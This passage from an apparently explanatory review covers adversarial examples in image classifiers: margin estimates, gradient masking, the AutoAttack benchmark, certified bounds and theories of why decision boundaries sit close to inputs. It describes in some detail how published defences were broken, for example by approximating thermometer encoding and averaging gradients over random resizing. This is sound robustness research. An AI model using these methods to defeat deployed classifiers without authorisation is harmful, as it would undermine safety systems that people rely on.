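They tested the rule itself more thoroughly, on four convolutional classifiers with 1,000 random images each. For subspaces with between 1/4 and 1/100 of the dimensions, the distance they found was on average 1.00 to 1.10 times the prediction. This ratio varied more for individual images, with a standard deviation of up to 0.34 in the smallest subspaces. These results support the rule better than they support the curvature condition. The rule might hold even for boundaries that violate the condition, because a random subspace will seldom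 line up with the few strongly curved directions described in the previous section.

Fawzi and colleagues also built a subspace from the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", placed at random positions and sizes in an image. Adding a barely visible combination of these words changed the model's label for the image to "pineapple". The attack succeeded even though it was confined to a subspace with about 1/228 as many dimensions as the image.

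### Errors in noise and distance to the boundary

Random noise does cause some errors, and their frequency can be used to estimate the margin. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, begin with a linear model. They add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every input value. The part of this noise perpendicular to the boundary is a single Gaussian number, also with standard deviation σ, whatever the dimension of the input. The label changes when that number exceeds the margin. If a share μ of the noisy copies get the wrong label, then

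margin = −σΦ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, so with σ = 0.1 the boundary lies at a distance of 0.233. The typical length of the noise itself is σ√n for n input values, or 0.1 × √3,072 ≈ 5.54. A linear model that handles 99% of random perturbations of length 5.54 therefore has an error about 24 times closer to the image. With only three input values the typical noise length would be 0.17, which is shorter than the margin.

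To see whether deep networks behave similarly, Ford and colleagues found the noise level that produced a 1% error rate for each test image. They compared it with the distance to the nearest error that projected gradient descent could find. Most results for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks were close to the prediction for a linear model. The adversarially trained network differed most from the prediction, and its boundary was farther away than predicted. The search stopped at a distance of 1, so it couldn't measure larger margins.

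A related theorem holds for a boundary of any shape. If a share μ of the noisy copies of an image are errors, and μ is below one half, then at least half of the noisy copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. For a given μ, no boundary puts the typical noisy copy farther from an error than a flat one does. The theorem only bounds distances from the noisy copies, so the link between noise and the original image's margin still depends on the boundary being roughly flat.

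### When the search fails

Most attacks follow the gradient of the loss, which can vanish even when the boundary is close. The image from the first section has logits of 4.1 for "dog", 3.6 for "cat" and 0.2 for "horse". Multiplying every logit the model outputs by 1,000 leaves the boundary where it was, but lowers the probability of "cat" from 37% to e⁻⁵⁰⁰, which single-precision arithmetic rounds to zero. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability. Its gradient is a weighted sum of the logits' gradients, in which each wrong class's weight is its probability and the correct class's weight is its probability minus one. After the multiplication, all these weights round to zero, so the attack has no direction to follow.

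*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) describes a published CIFAR-10 model by Atzmon and colleagues in which nearly every entry of the gradient was zero. Projected gradient descent barely reduced the model's accuracy. Dividing the logits by a constant made the same attack far more effective.

Vanishing gradients can also arise unintentionally. Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026), in *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume*, saw them in networks they had trained well past the point of best test performance. Far from the boundary, many gradients were exactly zero, and the fast gradient sign method became much less effective.

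Researchers call the general problem gradient masking: the model gives an attacker no useful gradients to follow, though its boundary may be as close to the inputs as before. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were said to withstand "white-box" attackers, who have full access to the model. Seven relied on masked gradients, and new attacks defeated six of these completely and the seventh partially.

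One of the seven, thermometer encoding, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. As the pixel brightens, the code stays constant and then jumps, so it has no useful gradient. Athalye and colleagues used the real encoding to compute the model's prediction but a smooth ramp to compute the gradient. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong, but following it for many steps still takes the input across the boundary. The defence combined the encoding with adversarial training and had a reported accuracy of 80% at an L∞ budget of 0.031. The new attack reduced this to 30%, while adversarial training alone kept about 50%, so adding the encoding had made the model less robust.

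Another defence resized and padded each image at random before classifying it. The gradient for one random choice doesn't reliably show how to fool the model under another, and the strongest attack the defence's designers tried left accuracy at 32.8%. Athalye and colleagues reduced it to zero by averaging the gradient over many random choices.

They also listed five warning signs of masked gradients:

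- A one-step attack does better than an iterative one.
- An attack without access to gradients does better than one with access.
- An attack with an unlimited budget fails on some images.
- Random sampling finds errors within the budget where the gradient attack finds none.
- A larger budget doesn't raise the success rate.

None of these should happen if the search is working well. An attacker who can change an image without limit, for instance, could replace it with a photograph of something else. The signs therefore show that a search is failing, but their absence doesn't show that it has succeeded. Athalye and colleagues warned that the list might not cover every case. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) objected that researchers had nonetheless come to treat it as a sufficient test, especially for defences that inject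 random noise into a network.

Ford and colleagues suggest measuring accuracy in Gaussian noise, a check that needs no gradients. If a defence moves the boundary farther from the inputs, it should usually reduce errors in noise too. Several ImageNet defences known to mask gradients, including JPEG compression and random resizing, did not reduce these errors. But the check can also make a working defence look ineffective. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST model resists small L∞ perturbations, yet its accuracy in noise with σ = 0.3 was 78.2%, against 96.9% for an ordinary model. It appears to threshold its inputs, treating each pixel as either black or white, which breaks the linear relationship between noise and margin.

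### A standard set of attacks

Croce and Hein responded to a series of broken defences with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning for each new model. AutoAttack succeeds on an image if any of the four attacks changes the model's label for it.

Two of the attacks are versions of projected gradient descent that choose their own step size. They begin with steps of 2ε and check their progress at intervals. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or the best result has stopped improving, they halve the step and restart from the best point so far. One version uses cross-entropy. The other uses a loss based on the gap between the correct logit and its highest rival, divided by the gap between the first and third highest logits. For the dog image this ratio is 0.5/3.9, or about 0.13, and multiplying the logits by 1,000 leaves it unchanged. (The version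 in the final set aims at one wrong class at a time, with a slightly different denominator.)

The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that crosses the boundary. The fourth, Square Attack, makes random changes and keeps those that help, using the model's output scores rather than its gradients.

Their results on four CIFAR-10 models show why a single attack isn't enough. Mądry and colleagues' model uses plain adversarial training, and the other three come from defence papers by Atzmon and colleagues, Pang and colleagues, and Xiao and colleagues. The L∞ budget is always 0.031, about 8 steps on an 8-bit scale. The figures are percentages of test images classified correctly.

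| Model | No attack | Cross-entropy | Logit ratio | FAB | Square Attack | All four | Originally reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 | 47.04 |
| Atzmon | 81.30 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 | 43.17 |
| Pang | 93.52 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 | 31.4 |
| Xiao | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.4 |

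On Mądry and colleagues' model, the success rates of the three gradient-based attacks are within half a percentage point of each other. On Pang and colleagues' model, the cross-entropy attack fails on nearly every image, while two other attacks succeed on all of them. On Xiao and colleagues' model, FAB finds no adversarial examples, and the attack that doesn't use gradients does best, which is one of the warning signs above.

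Across 49 models without random components, AutoAttack found a lower robust accuracy than each model's original paper had reported, with one exception. The gap exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. In the exception, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher than the original, which came from a search with 180 restarts that required far more computation. The most robust models used variants of adversarial training. In 2020, the most robust CIFAR-10 model at this perturbation budget was one that Carmon and colleagues had trained with additional data. Its accuracy was 89.69% without an attack and 59.53% under attack.

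Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test and didn't claim it was the strongest possible attack. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, adopted it as a standard test for comparing models. By 2022 the leaderboard covered more than 120 defended models, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), and gave each model's best known robust accuracy alongside its AutoAttack result. Both figures matter because an attacker who studies a particular defence may do better than a fixed set of attacks.

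### Norm, input, aim and access

An attack can succeed under one norm and fail under another because their budgets allow different perturbations. For example, the two most common budgets for CIFAR-10, 8/255 in L∞ and 0.5 in L2, each allow perturbations that the other forbids. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues report that adversarial training against L∞ perturbations may give no protection against L1 perturbations.

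Success also depends on the individual input. In the measurements described in the previous section, a perturbation of length 0.1 was enough to fool the same network on some images but not on others. A model's average margin can hide this variation. Suppose one model has margins of 0.1 and 1.9 on two images, and another has 0.9 on both. The first has the larger average margin, but an attacker limited to perturbations of length 0.5 can fool it on one image and can't fool the second model on either.

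Getting a model to give a particular wrong label is harder than getting it to give any wrong label, because the boundary with the chosen class may not be the nearest. In an example from Ford and colleagues, an attack aimed at "miniature poodle" reached that label at a distance of 0.189 from a photograph of a panda, while an attack free to choose any label reached "indri", a kind of lemur, at 0.024.

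Targeting specific wrong classes can help an attack succeed even when any error would count. Croce and Hein compared untargeted attacks to attacks that tried nine wrong classes in turn. With the logit-ratio loss, the targeted version did better on 35 of 36 models trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. For one of these models, robust accuracy was 48.41% under the untargeted attack and 35.93% under the targeted one. Trying one class at a time probably keeps the search from settling on a class whose boundary only appears closest at the start. On MNIST, untargeted attacks usually did better.

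The attacker's access to the model affects how they search for adversarial examples but doesn't change the decision boundary. Square Attack uses only the model's output scores and makes up to 5,000 queries per image, yet on Mądry and colleagues' model it came within about nine percentage points of the full set of attacks. On all nine MNIST models it matched or beat each of the gradient-based attacks. Other attacks use only the final label and rely on the boundary being locally flat to infer which way to move. An attacker who can't query the model can still build perturbations on a second model and hope that they transfer.

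Hiding the gradients or the scores makes an attack slower or less reliable without making the margin larger. Athalye and colleagues argue that evaluators shouldn't count such delays as robustness. If an attack takes ten seconds on one model and one second on another but succeeds equally often on both, the two models are equally robust.

### Bounds from above and below

A successful attack gives only an upper bound on the margin, and a failed attack gives no bound because the search may have missed an error. For the same reason, accuracy measured under attack is an upper bound on true robust accuracy, and a better attack can only lower the measured value.

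A lower bound requires a proof that no perturbation within some distance changes the label. Ford and colleagues note that computing robustness exactly is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast as networks grow. Verification methods therefore often use a conservative approximation. One simple method computes an interval that contains every value each unit can take. If each input value can move by up to ε, a unit's weighted sum can move by at most ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Repeating this calculation layer by layer gives the lowest possible logit for the correct class and the highest possible logit for each rival. If the correct class's lowest logit is above every rival's highest, the image is safe. The intervals include combinations of values that no real input could produce, so this method may fail to certify a safe image.

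Together, a proof and an attack can narrow a model's robust accuracy to a small range. Zhang and colleagues trained an MNIST model with verification in mind, and a proof showed that at least 93.32% of test images were safe at an L∞ budget of 0.3. AutoAttack left 93.96% correctly classified, so the true figure lies between the two, and only 64 of the 10,000 test images remain undecided. The attacks in the original paper had left 96.38% correctly classified.

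Randomised smoothing builds a new classifier from an existing network and gives a lower bound on the length of any perturbation that changes the new classifier's output. The new classifier adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the input, has the network label each one, and returns the most common label. If that label wins a share p of the copies, with p above one half, then no L2 perturbation shorter than σΦ⁻¹(p) can change the result. With p = 0.99 and σ = 0.1, the guaranteed distance is 0.233, as in the linear example above, but here the guarantee holds for a network boundary of any shape. A flat boundary is the worst case because, among all regions that contain 1% of the noisy copies, one with a flat edge gains share fastest as the input moves towards it.

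The share p is estimated from a finite sample, so the guarantee holds only with high confidence. It also applies only to the vote, not to the underlying network, whose boundary may be much closer to the input. Croce and Hein judged in 2020 that provable defences, including smoothing, couldn't yet match the measured robustness of adversarial training against large perturbations on datasets such as CIFAR-10.

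## Why is the boundary so close to ordinary inputs?

Adversarial training moves the decision boundary several times farther from CIFAR-10 photographs and lowers a network's accuracy by only about four percentage points. Accurate classification therefore doesn't require a boundary that lies 0.1 from a typical image, yet ordinary training produces one. Researchers have been proposing explanations for more than ten years, but *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) still reported no consensus on the mechanism. Some explanations attribute the close boundary to the models' architecture and others to the data. Other accurate models trained on the same data should share the weakness if the data causes it, but may not if the architecture does.

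### Many small effects that add up

Goodfellow and colleagues argue that deep networks are vulnerable because many tiny changes to the input add up, as they did for the linear classifier in the first section. Engineers choose components such as the ReLU because nearly linear functions are easy to train, and they tune more curved components, such as the sigmoid, to stay in their nearly linear range. If a network is almost linear around an image, a single step along the sign of the gradient should usually fool it.

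On MNIST, one step with ε = 0.25 raised the error rate of a maxout network, which is built from piecewise linear units, to 89.4%. The network's logits changed almost linearly as an image moved farther in the same direction.

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" also tested a model that isn't close to linear, a radial basis function (RBF) network, in which each unit responds only to inputs near one particular point. The same attack caused a 55.4% error rate, but the network's average confidence in its mistakes was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on unmodified images. However, shallow RBF networks generalise poorly, and every deeper version nonlinear enough to resist the attack had a high error rate on its own training data.

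Two competing explanations failed when tested. If adversarial examples came from the quirks of individual networks, averaging many networks should remove them, but an attack on an ensemble of twelve still caused a 91.1% error rate. If they came from training networks only to predict labels, a model that also learned to represent the images themselves should resist them, but its error rate under attack was 97.5%.

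Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, object to the argument because the perturbation's effect on the score has to be compared with the score itself, and both grow when an image gains pixels. They enlarged MNIST 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, which gives 51 times as many dimensions, and trained a linear support vector machine (SVM) on each version. Both had an error rate of 2.7%. Fooling them on 99% of the digits took an L2 perturbation of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones, or about 0.16 per pixel in both cases.

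They also constructed a problem in which a linear SVM has no adversarial examples. Each image has 100 × 100 pixels. The left half is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. The SVM learns to ignore the left half and weight the right half evenly, so an attacker can reach the boundary only by turning the whole right half grey, which anyone would notice. The model is linear and has 10,000 inputs, so linearity and high dimension together aren't enough to cause adversarial examples.

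I think a narrower version of the linear argument survives.

In a nearly linear model, small effects add up, but whether their total exceeds the gap between the classes depends on how the weights relate to the data. In the black-and-white problem, every useful pixel carries a strong signal, whereas the example in the first section assumed a small gap.

### High dimension on its own

Another argument based on dimension applies to every classifier, linear or not. Gilmer and colleagues developed it in 2018 using an artificial problem whose two classes are concentric spheres.

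On a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions, each coordinate of a random point is approximately Gaussian, with standard deviation 1/√n, so in high dimensions nearly the whole sphere lies close to its equator. Mathematicians call this concentration of measure. If a classifier mislabels a share μ of the sphere, the errors are farthest from everything else when they form a cap around one pole. The edge of that cap is about −Φ⁻¹(μ)/√n from the equator, so at least half of the sphere lies within roughly that distance of an error, however the errors are arranged.

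In 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1% gives a distance of 0.10 to the nearest error. An error rate of one in a million gives 0.21, while two random points on the sphere are about 1.41 apart. So even an almost perfect classifier would have errors near most inputs. The theorem by Ford and colleagues about Gaussian noise uses the same geometry.

Shafahi and colleagues asked in the title of a 2018 paper whether adversarial examples are inevitable. Arguments that they are need data that spread over many dimensions, but photographs occupy a very small part of pixel space. For data on a unit sphere in only 16 dimensions, for example, a 1% error rate would allow a distance of about 0.58 to the nearest error.

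Measurements of the boundary also suggest that concentration isn't what keeps it so close to ordinary inputs. Concentration limits how large the typical margin can be, and that limit falls as the error rate rises. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network makes more errors on ordinary images than the standard one, so its limit is lower, yet its boundary is farther away. The standard network's margin must therefore be well below its own limit.

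### A boundary that leans towards the data

Tanay and Griffin's own explanation starts from the fact that images occupy only a thin region of the input space. Training and testing check the boundary only in that region, so elsewhere it can run in almost any direction.

Suppose two classes lie at x = 1 and x = −1 and never vary in a second direction, z. The boundary x = 0 is 1 away from both. If we rotate it about the midpoint by θ, every data point keeps its label, but the distance shrinks to cos θ, which is 0.16 at 81 degrees and 0.017 at 89 degrees. An attacker can then cross the boundary with a small move, mainly along z.

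Real data vary a little in most directions, so tilting the boundary changes the labels of some points. Tanay and Griffin calculated how many for Gaussian data with a million times less variance along z than along x. Increasing the tilt from 9 to 81 degrees changed the labels of only 0.2% of the points.

They attribute strong tilting to overfitting. In their black-and-white problem, they replaced 5% of the images with pure noise, which no rule can classify reliably. An SVM with regularisation, a penalty that discourages large weights, misclassified some training images, and its boundary tilted by about 3 degrees from the one halfway between the class averages. Without regularisation, the SVM separated even the noise images in its training set, but its boundary tilted by about 87 degrees, and faint, noise-like perturbations could fool it. On MNIST, weakening the regularisation increased the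 tilt from about 4 to 83 degrees, and past a certain point the error rate on new digits also rose.

They suggested that deep networks have a curved version of this problem, but didn't test it. Their results also show that ordinary regularisation doesn't reliably prevent the problem. When they rescaled the digits so that all directions had equal variance, a regularised SVM's error rate fell to 1.5%, but its boundary tilted by 90 degrees and came within about 10⁻¹⁸ of the images. The penalty limited the weights on the rescaled digits, where distances no longer matched those between the original images.

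### Patterns that people do not use

If overfitting were the whole cause, the patterns that attackers exploit should be useless on new images. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that many of these patterns are real clues to the class. They use "feature" for any function f that assigns a number to an image, whether or not a network encodes it. With two classes labelled y = 1 and y = −1, and f rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, a feature is useful if

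E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0

and robustly useful if it still points to the right class after the worst allowed perturbation:

E[ minimum over allowed δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ for some γ > 0

Here E is the average over the data. A non-robust feature is useful but fails the second condition. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it does not distinguish between robust and non-robust features.

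To test this, Ilyas and colleagues took each training image, such as a photograph of a dog, and chose a new class for it, such as "cat". They added a small perturbation that made a standard network classify the image as "cat", and labelled the result "cat". To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled. They then trained a new network on this set and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled images.

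In one version they chose the new class at random, so the visible shapes carried almost no information about the label. In the other, they relabelled each class as one particular other class. A network that relied on shapes would then learn to label dogs as cats, for example, and get the test images wrong. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues repeated both versions in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026). The table gives accuracy on ordinary test images. Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10.

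| Training set | CIFAR-10, Ilyas | Restricted ImageNet, Ilyas | CIFAR-10, Crawford |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% | 94.1% |
| Perturbed, random new label | 63.3% | 87.9% | 62.0% |
| Perturbed, fixed new label | 43.7% | 64.4% | 33.4% |

The fresh networks had learned something from the perturbations that also applied to unperturbed photographs. This would be hard to explain if the perturbations exploited only accidents of the first network's training.

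In a related experiment, Ilyas and colleagues altered unrelated images until each produced the same internal activations in an adversarially trained network as one of the original training images. A network trained in the ordinary way on these altered images was somewhat robust, which suggests that removing fragile patterns from the data can move the boundary farther from ordinary inputs without changing the training method.

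Their theory uses two Gaussian classes and shows that, for a fixed total variance, vulnerability is lowest when the data vary equally in all directions. An invented example shows why. Suppose the class averages are (1, 0.1) and (−1, −0.1), with standard deviations of 1 and 0.02 in the two coordinates. The first coordinate alone gives 84% accuracy. The second differs less between the classes but has so little noise that it alone gives nearly 100% accuracy. The most accurate classifier weights each coordinate by its average divided by its variance, which gives weights of 1 and 250. Its boundary is only about 0.10 from the class averages, compared with 1 if it used the first coordinate alone. The boundary has tilted, as in Tanay and Griffin's account, but the cause is the informative second coordinate rather than overfitting.

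### Are all adversarial examples like this?

In one of several published replies, Goh pointed out that perturbations might leak a little robust information into the randomly labelled set, and showed that a network could gain a small amount of accuracy from it. Leakage can't explain the version with fixed labels, where robust features point to the wrong class.

Nakkiran raised a more serious objection. He built adversarial examples that fooled one network but not others trained in the same way, and found that a new network couldn't learn to classify ordinary images from them. Crawford and colleagues got the same result, with accuracies of 11.3% for random labels and 7.8% for fixed ones. After a random crop, flip, small rotation or colour change, the attacked network correctly labelled about 86% of these examples, whereas about 95% of ordinary adversarial examples kept their wrong label. Ilyas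 and colleagues accept that such examples exist, and claim only that useful non-robust features are enough to make a network vulnerable.

Crawford and colleagues tried to measure how common each kind is. They trained four more copies of a ResNet-50 from different random starting weights and checked whether a perturbation made for the original network also changed the copies' average output. They counted an example as a "bug" of the original network if the change was less than a tenth of the usual difference between images of the two classes. By this measure, bugs made up 64.3% of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 at an L∞ budget of 1/255, 39.6% at 3/255 and 0.2% at 8/255.

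The two weaknesses also responded differently to training. Sharpness-aware minimisation, a method that looks for weights where small changes barely affect the loss, reduced the share of bugs at 1/255 to 27.8%. But the perturbation needed to change the copies' predictions stayed at about 0.013 per pixel. Adversarial training raised it to 0.051.

However, all five networks had the same architecture, so the test can't distinguish a pattern in the data from a weakness that this architecture always produces. A test with copies of different architectures would be more informative.

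Researchers also disagree about robust features. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether the non-robust ones are truly useful and, according to Crawford and colleagues, suggests that robust features alone don't make a model robust. In their replication, a network trained on the altered images kept 42.2% accuracy at a budget of 3/255 but only 2.0% at 8/255, where adversarial training kept 61.6%. Crawford and colleagues reply that the network had relearned non-robust features, because patterns that are robust as a whole can contain fragile parts. Most successful attacks on the network at 8/255 also changed the output of its copies, which supports this explanation.

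### A boundary with shallow dents

*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, 2021) also starts from the thin surface on which images lie, but describes how training brings the boundary towards it. The paper compares the boundary to a sheet of metal that starts in a random position. Each update hammers the sheet towards training images that are on the wrong side of it, and leaves it alone around the others. Most blows therefore push the sheet towards the image surface, and it soon lies close to that surface. A slower phase then makes shallow dents, so that the sheet passes just below the images of one class and just above those of the other. If the score changes steeply off the surface, shallow dents are enough, and the boundary stays close to the images.

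They observed both phases directly in a small two-layer network with data on a line or a plane. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, they measured only the average distance from test images to the boundary, which fell during the first few passes through the training data and then fluctuated.

To test the idea on real images, they approximated the image surface with an autoencoder and restricted attacks to directions along it or off it. Attacks off the surface needed perturbations only 1% to 3% longer than unrestricted attacks. Attacks along it needed perturbations about 3.6 times as long on MNIST, 6.2 times on CIFAR-10 and 5.7 times on ImageNet. The perturbations along the surface often looked meaningful, such as a ring added to the top of a 7 to make a 9.

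These ratios are weaker evidence than they appear. The approximate surfaces had 16 of 784 dimensions for MNIST, 128 of 3,072 for CIFAR-10 and 3,584 of 150,528 for ImageNet. By the √(d/m) rule from the previous section, an attacker confined to a random subspace of the same size would need perturbations about 7.0, 4.9 and 6.5 times as long as the margin. The image surface was harder to attack than a random subspace only on CIFAR-10. Perturbations point mostly off the surface, but on MNIST and ImageNet they do so no more than chance would predict. Shamir and colleagues made a similar comparison and suggested that MNIST differs because a linear classifier works on it.

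They also offer a different reading of the relabelled images. Suppose cats and guacamoles lie at height 0, and the first network's boundary passes at −ε under the cats and at +ε over the guacamoles. The attack moves cats down to −2ε and labels them "guacamole", and moves guacamoles up to +2ε and labels them "cat". A second network must place its boundary above the moved cats and below the moved guacamoles. If its dents are also ε deep, the boundary again passes at −ε and +ε, so the network classifies the original images correctly.

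This is an elegant account of the training images, but it doesn't explain why the dents are in the right places for new images. Something in a new cat image must determine which way the boundary bends near it, and this could well be a non-robust feature. The pictures also show only one direction off the surface, while CIFAR-10 images have thousands. They don't explain why the boundary is close in dozens of these directions and far in most others.

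### What random weights leave behind

A network's starting weights may also contribute. For example, an untrained two-layer ReLU network might have 3,072 inputs, m hidden units with random weights of variance 1/3,072, and output weights of +1/√m or −1/√m. For an input of length √3,072, about 55, the score and the length of its gradient are both typically about 0.7. The linear estimate divides the score by the gradient's length, so it puts the boundary about 1 away, or roughly 1/55 of the input's length.

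Theorists have proved versions of this result for several kinds of random network. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) extends it to convolutional networks, using the same family of geometric results as the argument about spheres. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) continues that work.

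Training doesn't necessarily remove the weakness. Each gradient step changes a hidden unit's weights by a combination of the training inputs. If all the training inputs lie in a flat subspace through the origin, so does every change, and the part of the weights perpendicular to the subspace keeps its random starting value. The network can then classify all its training data correctly and still respond strongly to a perturbation perpendicular to the subspace. The earlier paper *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* studies this setting. Smaller starting weights reduce this response. A penalty that shrinks all weights during training also reduces it, because the updates from the data never restore the perpendicular part.

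Photographs don't lie in a flat subspace, so this case is idealised, but it suggests one source of Crawford and colleagues' bugs. Leftover weights carry no information about the classes and depend on the network's random start, so an attack that relied on them should rarely fool a copy trained from a different start.

### Data or architecture?

The explanations make different demands on the model and on the data.

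| Explanation | What it requires of the model | What it requires of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Accumulated small effects | A nearly linear response around inputs | Classes separated by weak signals across many inputs |
| Concentration of measure | Only some errors | Spread over many dimensions |
| Tilted boundary | Training that permits large weights on small variations | Directions with little variation |
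| Non-robust features | Training that rewards accuracy alone | Predictive patterns that small changes can reverse |
| Dented boundary | Gradual training from a random start | Images close to a thin surface |
| Leftover random weights | Large starting weights and little shrinkage | Inputs confined to a subspace |

Several of these explanations can be true together. A predictive direction with little variation is a non-robust feature, and a boundary that uses it will tilt. If the network is also nearly linear, an attacker can exploit that direction in one step. Shamir and colleagues call their account complementary to Ilyas and colleagues' account, and associate directions off the image surface with non-robust features. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) likewise presents superposition, in which a network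 encodes more features than it has dimensions, as a sufficient but not necessary cause.

Other claims do conflict. Tanay and Griffin guessed that overfitting is the main cause in deep networks, but the relabelling results count against this, because fresh networks learned to classify ordinary images from the perturbations. Those results don't count against tilting itself. Ilyas and colleagues and Shamir and colleagues also disagree about adversarial training. It should make a network rely on different patterns if non-robust features are the cause, as Ilyas and colleagues claim, but it should deepen the dents and leave most of the boundary where it was if Shamir and colleagues are right.

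The non-robust-feature account applies to the widest range of models, because it requires only that a model learn whatever improves accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues found that their altered images gave similar results when the new network had a different architecture from the one used to make them. The linear account implies a close boundary only for nearly linear models, and the behaviour of RBF networks shows that architecture can matter. None of the data-based explanations implies a particular curvature, so an untested architecture trained on the same images is more likely to have a close boundary than a flat one.

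## What happens inside the network when an attack works?

The explanations in the previous section treat a network as a function from pixels to scores. The network computes those scores through many layers, each using the activations of the layer before. For an attack to work, a perturbation that changes each pixel value by a fraction of a percent has to grow through these layers until it reverses the order of two logits. Recent work on how this happens has focused on superposition, in which a layer encodes more features than it has dimensions.

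### Growth through the layers

Write h⁽ˡ⁾(x) for the representation of input x at layer l, meaning the vector of activations computed there. A perturbation δ shifts it by

δ⁽ˡ⁾ = h⁽ˡ⁾(x + δ) − h⁽ˡ⁾(x)

*Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026), a paper on classifiers of network traffic, gives a bound for ReLU networks:

‖δ⁽ˡ⁾‖₂ ≤ σₘₐₓ(W⁽ˡ⁾) · ‖δ⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾‖₂

Here σₘₐₓ is the largest singular value of the layer's weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch any vector. The ReLU doesn't increase the stretch because it never moves two numbers farther apart. Twenty layers that each stretch by up to 1.3 could make a shift 190 times longer, while twenty layers with a limit of 0.9 would shrink it to an eighth of its length or less. A shift grows at the maximum rate only if it points in the most-stretched direction at every layer. Random noise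 almost never does, but a gradient attack searches for perturbations whose effect reaches the logits.

In *The Anatomy of Adversarial Attacks* (2024), Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues measured the shift in five convolutional networks trained on ImageNet by comparing the activations for original and attacked photographs. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. The similarity fell faster and faster with depth. In the final layers of ResNet50 and MobileNet, it was close to 0.2 under projected gradient descent. An attack designed to find the smallest perturbation that changes the network's output usually caused a smaller shift.

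They sampled only four layers per network, which is too few to tell steady growth from a sudden jump. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) reports sudden jumps, based on measurements at every layer. Attacks amplified the shift far more often than harmless changes to the image did, but only at a few transitions between layers. *The Shape of Adversarial Influence* (2025) reports that in a language model, the activations for adversarial and ordinary inputs diverge around layer 12.

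Even so, the early layers may be the best place to stop an attack. *Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers* (2025) reports that neutralising an attack's effect at the first layer alone restored high accuracy, whereas neutralising it only at the late layers left accuracy near zero. A perfect repair would restore accuracy at any depth, because the later layers would then compute their usual values. The late repairs were therefore probably incomplete, and an attack seems easier to remove before it has spread.

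### Features that share dimensions

To explain why the shift ends up favouring a wrong class, we need some account of what the activations represent. Much of the research on this assumes that a network encodes each feature, such as "has fur" or "is in French", as a direction in its representation. If feature i has direction vᵢ, of length 1, and is present with strength aᵢ, then

h = Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ

A later layer can read off feature j by projecting h onto vⱼ:

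vⱼ · h = aⱼ + Σᵢ≠ⱼ aᵢ(vⱼ · vᵢ)

The first term is the true strength of feature j. The sum is interference from the other features, each weighted by how much its direction overlaps with vⱼ. If all the directions are perpendicular, the interference is zero. But a space of d dimensions can hold only d perpendicular directions, so if a network encodes more than d features, some of their directions must overlap.

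Stevinson and colleagues argue that this is normal in large networks. ResNet-18, a small residual network, scores the 1,000 ImageNet classes from a representation of 512 numbers. The language model Llama 3 8B scores more than 128,000 tokens from a representation of 4,096 numbers.

Networks can usually tolerate the overlap because most features are absent from any one input. Suppose 400 features each overlap a target feature by 0.1, and an ordinary input contains four of them at strength 1. Those four add 0.4 to the target's readout. If the network subtracts 0.5 before applying a ReLU, this interference disappears.

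An attacker can instead nudge all 400 features by 0.05. Each nudge adds only 0.005 to the target's readout, but together they add 400 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 2.0, far more than the network subtracts. Nudges of the same size with random signs would typically move the readout by about 0.1. If each feature were a separate input, the attacker's perturbation would have an L2 length of 1.0, and a perturbation of that length applied to the target feature alone would raise its readout by only 1.0.

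This is the same arithmetic as in the linear classifier in the first section, with features in place of pixels. It also suggests why perturbations look like noise to people, since most of the features an attacker nudges are unrelated to the target. Gorton and Lewis add that features the attacker falsely activates in one layer become inputs to the next, where they can cause more interference.

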